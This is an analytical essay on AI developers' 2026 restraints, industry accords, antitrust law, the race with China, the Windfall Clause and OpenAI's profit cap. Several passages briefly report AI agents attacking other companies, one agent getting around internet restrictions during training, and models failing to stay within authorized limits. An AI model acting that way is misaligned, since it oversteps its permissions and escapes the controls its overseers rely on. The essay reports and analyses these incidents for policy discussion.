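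Altman still thought the whole industry would have to agree on safety standards, but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Competition for staff may have encouraged him to pause. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed if OpenAI had not paused, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

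### Employees ask for the ability to slow down

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signatories wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Their testimony is useful because they know the companies well. However, signing required little of them, and competition is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down anyway.

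The statement did not ask anyone to pause, and its signatories disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. That would help if developers are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

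### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

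He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development by itself. That step mainly lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its other promises. Amodei thought some forms of the second step would need government support for legal reasons, but he also urged companies to start working on voluntary standards while they waited for laws, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

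The replies from other companies differed more than they seemed to. Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators in on the same terms. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

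Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward", Business Standard reported. In July, he had proposed an industry body that would test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman.

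OpenAI soon had to stop work again. On September 20, one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

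### What the White House Accord binds

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* sets out its four layers of oversight. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems;
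- give an internal team responsibility for checking that these controls work;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a method for testing models. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, as New York drivers choose lenient garages.

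The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law, but they did not agree to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Developers have found it harder to give evaluators access than to promise it. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks developers haven't given evaluators the same access as employees because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive and annoying. Competition therefore limits transparency, even among companies that want outsiders to trust them.

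### What the companies held back and what they released

Both companies made new proposals on November 30. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but asked for a law to slow the most dangerous kind of progress. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Officials could also block the training or release of models with inadequate safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

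Anthropic began a 14-day version of the wait on its own. It also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, while smaller research projects continued.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. A developer would have to show that it could control one level of capability before moving to the next, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how accurately a model predicts text, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different companies' results are hard to compare. OpenAI also asked every frontier developer to promise never to build superintelligence that would mean giving up human control, but gave no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

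The table separates what the companies did alone from what they offered to do with others.

| Restraint | Length | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release, starting in February | About four months | No |
| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release, announced in August | Two weeks | No |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | No new date reported | No |
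| Anthropic postponed pretraining, announced in November | At least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic began keeping new frontier models out of capability research | 14 days per model | No |
| Anthropic offered in June to support a full pause | Not specified | Yes, on developers in several countries |
| Amodei asked for a compulsory wait before using new models in research | 60 to 90 days per model | Yes, through a law |
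| OpenAI asked for a limit on superintelligence | Until safeguards are ready | Yes, it asked all frontier developers to join |

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. It followed with Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Haiku 5.5 on October 7, the day OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 interface to paying customers worldwide. Google announced a workplace agent the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

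These releases did not break the promises in the table. Amodei had asked companies to slow improvements in capability, not to stop selling AI, and Haiku 5.5, for example, costs about 75 percent less to run than its predecessor. But the releases show that OpenAI and Anthropic protected most of their current sales while they slowed parts of their research.

Google seems to have slowed least. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 and claimed that the last one placed first in a ranking of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is hostile to Amodei but reports his view that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

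Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month. This is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

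### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like that kind of agreement. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies under European law, which also applies to American companies with customers in the European Union. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its American counterpart is Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

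The penalties are large enough to deter companies even when they would probably win in court. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide sales, so one with sales of $50 billion could be fined $5 billion. Customers can also sue. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million people.

They conclude that companies can reduce the legal risk by designing their cooperation carefully. They can keep an agreement outside the prohibition altogether, or rely on Article 101(3), which exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. To qualify, an agreement must:

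- improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress;
- give consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- contain only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving it;
- leave substantial competition in the market.

A shared method of testing models could probably meet these conditions, since each company would still decide what to build and when to sell it. A maximum speed for AI research would be harder to defend, because Article 101(1) specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development, and because much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster would go to people who are not customers. The companies would also have to persuade a court that they could not achieve the same safety by acting separately. Competition between careless developers might be good evidence for that.

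American developers disagreed about how serious an obstacle competition law was. Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need an exemption from it before working on safety, but the company asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. Both positions are reasonable if Altman meant work that OpenAI could do alone. By November, lawyers were offering advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

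A law that required every company to slow down would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. Competition law is therefore a good reason for developers to ask for legislation before they slow down together, but it doesn't prevent any of them from pausing alone.

### Whom would a slowdown protect?

Critics say the leading companies want safety rules because the rules would hurt smaller competitors more. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, whose listing raised $81 billion, can afford government tests, resident evaluators and compulsory waits, while a new company would bear the same costs with a fraction of the funds. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also says that Amodei has no plan for supervising the officials who would enforce the rules.

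Slowing down could also make the leading companies more profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each improvement in AI costs far more than the last, so investors could see a clearer path to profit if companies stopped spending billions on an endless race. Members of a cartel gain in a similar way when they agree to produce less. The companies' willingness to slow down together is therefore weak evidence that their owners would give up returns for safety.

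Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where to draw that line. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the critics misunderstand how companies capture regulators. In his view, capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is paying close attention to AI and distrusts the industry.

The critics' argument is also stronger for some of Amodei's rules than for others. Audits and tests impose similar costs on large and small companies, which favors the large ones. A compulsory wait before using a new model in research hurts the leading company most, because companies behind it can use the time to catch up.

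Anthropic's private lobbying is better evidence than its essays. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Department of Commerce could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state AI safety laws. After critics objected, Anthropic promised to revise that part, and in November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

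The draft shows that Anthropic privately supported a rule that would bind it along with its rivals, but the rule was much weaker than the one Amodei publicly requested six weeks later. The company may have proposed what it thought Congress would accept, or it may have changed its mind. Either way, the difference is a reason to judge Anthropic's willingness by the bills it supports from now on, not by the essay alone.

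### Would China catch up?

Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and CBS News quoted him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His government does not want to lose America's lead over China. But in September, after meeting Xi Jinping, he agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The agreement could help the two countries manage an accident, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

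Epoch AI estimates America's average lead at seven months. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay by every American developer would shorten that lead by about a fifth, or a four-month lead by about a third. Repeated delays could eliminate the lead.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set developers back by less than its full length, because they could continue their research with older models and would lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. Chinese companies may also depend partly on American progress. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Chinese companies would have fewer stronger models to copy if American developers slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the state of the art much further if it did catch up.

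Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing distillation and the theft of models. He also wants to negotiate with China, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on tests before release would be harder, and agreeing on a limit on the speed of development harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other, according to ABC News.

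One weakness of the comparison, which Amodei partly acknowledges, is that it would be difficult to verify that a country was keeping its promise. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, describes Anthropic's idea of a pause across several countries as an extremely complex form of arms control.

There is little sign that Chinese developers have accepted similar limits. All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. China does regulate AI, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some humanlike agents before new rules took effect in July. But those rules cover services that people use, so a company can follow them without slowing the training of its next model.

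### Sacrifice or damage control?

OpenAI's August pause is weak evidence that it would give up returns for the public's safety. Its models had just attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and damaged its reputation. Models that break out of their test environment could also harm OpenAI itself. Even a company with no rivals and no concern for the public might have stopped to fix the same problem.

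Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence because it began in February, five months before the company disclosed its incidents. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the decision had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. That is his own estimate, and a company can still use a model for research while withholding it from customers. Still, in the same month that Anthropic abandoned its general promise to pause, it held back a product it could have sold.

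The November delay falls somewhere in between. Amodei says no incident caused it, but Anthropic used some of the time to protect its model from theft. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so it had a strong financial interest in preventing theft. The work on alignment, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, would do more to protect people outside the company.

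Investors do not seem to have punished the delay. Anthropic disclosed it before the listing and still raised a record sum. On November 30, when most people first heard about it, the shares rose 16 percent, according to UA.News. They also joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. But the rise does not support the idea that developers must race to keep their shareholders either.

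If Amodei means what he says, the waiting periods give a rough measure of how much rivalry reduces safety. He wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, but Anthropic waits only 14 days, and its rivals are free not to wait at all. Competition may account for the difference of 46 to 76 days. Some of the difference could have other causes, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the wait later. It is also easier to ask for a long wait than to accept one, and Congress had not yet required one.

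## The Windfall Clause, a promise to give away very large profits

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which a company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Unlike the pauses, audits and waiting periods of 2026, which were meant to improve safety, it would share AI companies' profits with the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, which they wrote at the University of Oxford with some funding from OpenAI.

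### Who pays, and how much

Any organization that builds or uses highly profitable AI could sign a Windfall Clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies. Signing is voluntary, but the promise is binding once made. The other party to the contract is the fund or charity that would receive the money.

The amount a company owes depends on its annual profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). The profit thresholds therefore rise as the world economy grows. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

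O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate their schedule with a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated | Profits in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
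| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay $488.12 billion, or 9.8 percent of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as a starting point for better designs.

"The Windfall Clause" found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent band, and only Saudi Aramco's profits were above the first threshold at the time. A developer could therefore become the most profitable company in the world and still donate very little. If world output is about $120 trillion, the 20 percent band starts at $1.2 trillion in profit, about 18 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

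The schedule also raises much less money from a competitive industry than from a monopoly. Five companies that each earned 0.9 percent of world output would together donate 0.04 percent of it. A single company with the same total profits would donate about 0.71 percent, almost 18 times as much.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three ways to distribute the donations. Experts could award grants to the projects that did most for human welfare, a trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary, or a fund could pay for uses of AI that serve the United Nations' development goals. If 10 billion people shared the $488 billion equally, each would get about $49 a year, which would matter to the very poor but would not replace anyone's wages.

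A government could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not object to that. Their main argument for a private promise is that a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, whereas a fund can spend the money anywhere. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests that a company could owe less if its taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit.

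### Why a company might sign early

A company that signs gets the benefits long before it has to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the promise to please customers, help the company recruit and make governments less likely to seize it or tax it heavily. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

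There is a precedent for giving money away to avoid political trouble. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare because it was worried about criticism and nationalization. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

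To estimate what signing would cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion every year from 2060. It would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever, starting in 41 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the present value of those payments, in billions of dollars, is

488.12 × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + …) ≈ 108.

A 1 percent chance of owing $108 billion has an expected cost of about $1.08 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues give a lower figure, $649 million, because they multiply by 0.9 for each year instead of dividing by 1.1, equivalent to a discount rate of about 11 percent. They compare the cost with the $414 million that the drug maker Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The corrected cost of $1.08 billion is 2.6 times Gilead's donation, but it covers the whole promise rather than a single year.

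Benefits worth $108 million a year would cover the cost. For a company with about 5,300 employees, as Anthropic had in September 2026, that is about $20,000 per employee a year. Easier recruitment alone might be worth that much to an AI developer.

The cost of signing rises steeply as the windfall gets closer and more likely. If a company signing in 2026 had a 10 percent chance of earning the same profits starting in 2036, its expected cost would be about $207 billion, and it would need about $21 billion a year in benefits to cover that cost. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regard the project as urgent.

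Waiting until a windfall looks likely would also make the legal argument for the promise much less convincing. American courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could expect at the time, so a promise with a low expected cost when they make it should survive a shareholder lawsuit, even if it later costs billions.

Competition lowers the expected cost of promising early to give away a windfall. If five equally strong companies compete for one windfall, each has a one-in-five chance of having to pay, so its expected cost is a fifth of what it would be if it were sure to win. The goodwill a company earns from the promise is also worth more when staff and customers can easily leave for a rival.

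A promise that costs little is weak evidence of good intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues call signing a costly signal, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that it costs little. A developer would also find it hard to tell investors both that it will transform the world economy and that a windfall is too unlikely to matter.

### Would investors prefer a company that has not signed?

Suppose two equally good developers need money for chips, but only one has signed the clause. The signatory's shareholders would give up part of their profits if those profits became very large, which is the outcome that makes AI shares attractive, so investors may prefer the other developer. That developer could then buy more chips and win the race, and the public would get nothing. If companies that sign also tend to be more careful, the winner would be more dangerous too. O'Keefe and colleagues raise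 this objection themselves and consider it valid.

The size of the effect depends on the schedule. In the $5 trillion example, the company gives away 9.8 percent of its profits. Ignoring taxes, signing would therefore lower its value by at most 9.8 percent, even if all of that value came from the chance of such profits. With that maximum loss, a company that could have raised the money it needed by selling 10 percent of itself would have to sell about 11 percent, and its existing owners would bear the cost.

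The clause affects investment more once a company reaches the 20 percent band. If its investors require a 10 percent return, a new data center has to earn 12.5 percent before the donation. A rival that had not signed would need only a 10 percent return from the same data center.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a signatory could donate shares instead of cash. It could then sell new investors a class of shares with a stronger claim to windfall profits than the charity's.

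Paying in shares makes little difference by itself. Giving a charity $1 billion of new shares costs the existing owners as much as selling those shares and donating the cash. Giving new investors priority over the charity also helps little, because priority matters when a company cannot pay everyone, and the clause applies only when the company is immensely profitable.

The reply does work if the new shares are completely exempt from the clause, but then every round of fundraising shrinks the donation. Once exempt shares make up half the company, the public gets half as much. The company could use the money from selling exempt shares to buy back the others, until it owed almost nothing.

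A company could instead give a charity a fixed block of shares when it signs, while the shares are cheap. Later investors would know what they were buying, and the founders and early investors would bear the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues call for more economic analysis and concede that the clause "may not be a project worth pursuing" if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

### A promise that binds only if every rival joins

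In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack propose a version of the clause that takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that no company is bound by the promise while a rival is not.

They add this clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which enmity, *e*, measures how much worse a rival's safe win is than a team's own. The winner donates a fraction τ of the prize. A new quantity, which can be written *d*, measures how much companies dislike the donation. It is 0 if they value the donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if they find it as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 1 − τ*d*, and a rival's safe win is worth (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*). The donation is worth the same to a company whoever wins, so it brings the two values closer together. Enmity falls from *e* to

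*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

In the earlier example of this race, the leader was 0.2 ahead, enmity was 0.5, and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If *d* is also 0.5, a pledge of three-quarters of the prize lowers enmity to 0.2, and the leader takes every precaution. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.625 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, because avoiding a disaster is worth more to them than the money they give up.

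The donations that O'Keefe and colleagues propose are far too small to have this effect. If the prize is the whole $5 trillion profit, the winner donates only 9.8 percent of it, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.42. Even a 50 percent donation, which is more than their schedule could require, would raise the leader's safety only to 0.6.

Companies may have to decide whether to join before they know who will lead. Bova, Müller and Harack consider two companies with *e* = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, which learn each other's position only once the race has begun. Without the clause, the probability of disaster is 23 percent, and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, the race is completely safe and each gets 1 − *d*, so they gain by joining if *d* is below 0.42.

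With five companies, their formulas give a 45 percent probability of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.33, so the companies would join if *d* were below 0.67. In this model, competition makes companies more willing to share because they have less to lose when the race is more dangerous.

If companies dislike the donation as much as a disaster, a partial pledge does not change enmity, so it makes the race no safer and no company has a reason to join. A leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution also has little reason to join. Its race is safe without the clause, but if it refused, the public would get no share of the prize. Everyone's promise would also be cancelled if any other competitor refused, including one in another country.

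Bova, Müller and Harack find that companies usually still prefer to have the clause after they learn who is ahead, and conclude that early promises are credible. But this comparison comes before anyone has won. Once a company has won safely, it no longer needs its rivals' restraint, and it gains by keeping the money unless someone can force it to pay.

### Making the winner pay

O'Keefe and colleagues believe the promise would be binding under American law, which tends to favor charities when donors break their pledges. Even a binding promise could be hard to enforce, as English law illustrates.

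The most difficult case is a developer that breaks the contract before earning a windfall, for example by selling its best technology to a company that has not signed. An English court would normally award damages, meaning enough money to put the charity where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. The court would have to estimate the chance that the technology would have produced a windfall, and would award nothing if it considered that chance merely speculative. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's technical records.

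A court can also order a company to carry out its contract, but English courts generally refuse to do this if:

- damages would be adequate compensation, as they often are for a promise to pay money;
- the charity gave nothing in return for the promise;
- the order would force the developer to break a contract with someone who had acted in good faith, such as an honest buyer of the technology.

A developer might therefore save money by breaking its promise. If keeping it would cost $488 billion and the charity had a 30 percent chance of winning that amount in court, breaking it would have an expected cost of about $146 billion, plus legal fees.

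O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a developer could not escape the clause by selling the technology, because the proceeds would count as profit. That is true if the profit from the sale reaches the higher bands. But with world output at $120 trillion, a developer that made a $1 trillion profit from the sale would owe only $8.8 billion, and the buyer could then earn trillions of dollars a year and owe nothing.

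Careful drafting could close some of these gaps. The charity could give something in return, so that the promise is not purely a gift. The contract could let experts decide how much a breach had cost the charity, although the developer would want sceptics on the panel. Both sides could agree in advance that a windfall is not speculative, but a court might reject that term as a penalty. A promise to issue a special class of shares might be easier to enforce than a promise of cash, since the charity could not buy those shares elsewhere.

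Even a well-written clause would depend on courts to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organizations in the world and might bribe or threaten the people responsible for enforcement.

### If the chief executive controls the donation

Chief executives might be more willing to sign if the clause paid them or let them direct the donations. To win companies' support, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving them some influence over how the money is spent. But the more control the winner gets, the more the clause could intensify the race. A chief executive who owned 1 percent of the company would have a $50 billion share of a $5 trillion profit. Control over the donation would give only the winner's chief executive influence over another $488 billion.

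This would undo the pledge's safety benefit in the model, because that benefit depends on a company valuing the donation equally whether it wins or loses. Suppose that, in the example with a three-quarters pledge, the winner values controlling the donation as much as keeping the money, while the loser values the donation as before. Enmity then returns to 0.5, and the leader's safety falls from 1 back to 0.4. The clause can avoid this by sending the money to the same independent fund whichever company wins.

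### Has any developer signed?

O'Keefe and colleagues don't name any developer that has signed a Windfall Clause, and neither do Bova, Müller and Harack. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, last edited in May 2025, still describes the clause as a proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a related promise by OpenAI, which had capped its investors' returns.

If developers did decline to sign in the early 2020s, the fear of losing investors would be a weak excuse, because the expected cost was so low at the time. Legal uncertainty, or a lack of pressure from staff and the public, could explain their refusal just as well. Investors would be a more serious obstacle in late 2026, when a windfall seemed closer and Anthropic had public shareholders who could object.

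## OpenAI's cap on investor profits and its removal

In 2019, OpenAI made a promise like the Windfall Clause. Investors could earn only a limited multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to a nonprofit. OpenAI made this promise when large profits were a distant prospect, which is when O'Keefe and colleagues recommend making one. It removed the limit in October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion.

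### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a company, OpenAI LP, that could offer investors a share of future profits. Vice, citing Wired, described this as an effort to compete with corporate laboratories such as Google DeepMind. Without that competition, OpenAI would have had less reason to seek investors and create the capped-profit company.

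OpenAI (2019) capped returns for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own any further return. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and employee in advance and expected the multiples to be lower in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

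The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

The cap would have taken a much larger share of profits from a winner than from a runner-up, so it was the kind of sharing that slows the race in Gan's model. But the model assumes that every developer shares the prize, and a cap of 100 times their investment still left OpenAI's investors a large reward for winning.

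### How investors came to reject it

In 2021, Altman said the cap for new investors was in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Investors were accepting tighter limits as OpenAI became less risky. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 percent a year, but OpenAI never acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to 207 times after four years. If the report was right, OpenAI had weakened the cap well before it proposed to remove it.

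The structure was also hard to understand. Investors held "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares, and Microsoft's 2023 deal gave it a claim on profits ahead of other investors (Fortune, 2024). When OpenAI confirmed in December 2024 that it planned to become a more conventional company, Fortune (2024) wrote that its unusual structure was making it harder to raise more money.

Investors had made much of their funding conditional on the change. They could otherwise have reclaimed a reported $26.6 billion from OpenAI's two latest funding rounds, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. In October 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank approved $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The two sums probably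 overlap.

These conditions are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own statements because billions of dollars depended on them. The conditions alone do not show whether investors disliked the cap, the nonprofit's control or the complexity. But SoftBank still approved the money after OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control, which suggests that investors would accept nonprofit control, at least in exchange for ordinary shares.

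### Altman's explanation

Altman explained the decision in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published on May 5. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", and that everyone would now hold ordinary stock.

The cap's removal is the most direct evidence that competition ended a promise to share gains, since OpenAI's chief executive gave strong rivals as the reason. But he did not explain why rivals made the cap a bad idea. He could have meant that a crowded industry would never produce the enormous profits the cap was supposed to redistribute, or that investors could now put their money elsewhere.

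Obsolete objects that if enormous profits were unlikely, the cap would have cost investors little, and they would have had no reason to demand its removal. It concludes that investors must have seen an appreciable chance of reaching their limits. It adds that playing down future profits helped OpenAI, because the nonprofit would then need less compensation for giving up its claim. Altman was still discussing the plan with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when he wrote the letter.

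The objection is weaker for investors with low caps. An investor whose returns were capped at five times their investment would reach the cap if OpenAI became just a very successful software company. That investor could want the cap removed even if they doubted that any developer would ever earn trillions.

The explanation about investors' alternatives fits the timing better. Investors accepted single-digit caps in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. By 2025, they could also back Anthropic or xAI, which Altman's letter describes as public benefit corporations, a legal form that doesn't limit investors' returns. O'Keefe and colleagues had foreseen this problem for a company that signed the Windfall Clause alone.

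However, OpenAI's need for money had also grown. In 2019 it spoke of investing billions, while Altman wrote in his letter of hundreds of billions and perhaps eventually trillions. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters that demand for AI was much greater than expected and that more capital would make acquisitions easier. A developer without rivals might have needed just as much computing to serve its customers, but investors would have had to accept its cap or stay out of the industry.

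### The new shares

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at that point:

| Owner | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
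| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI whose arrival an independent panel had verified, according to Fortune (2025).

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price set in advance. It will gain shares from the warrant if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The higher the price is above that threshold, the more shares it gets. If the set price is ten times the original share price and the shares rise twentyfold, the Foundation would get half a share for each share the warrant covers. OpenAI calls the possible addition "significant" but does not give its size.

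### When the cap would have paid more

Suppose that OpenAI is worth *V* in total, and that investors and employees can receive at most *C* before they all reach their caps. If they have first claim, the nonprofit gets nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. With an ordinary 26 percent stake, it gets 0.26*V* whatever happens. The cap gives the nonprofit more when

*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*,

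which simplifies to *V* > *C*/0.74.

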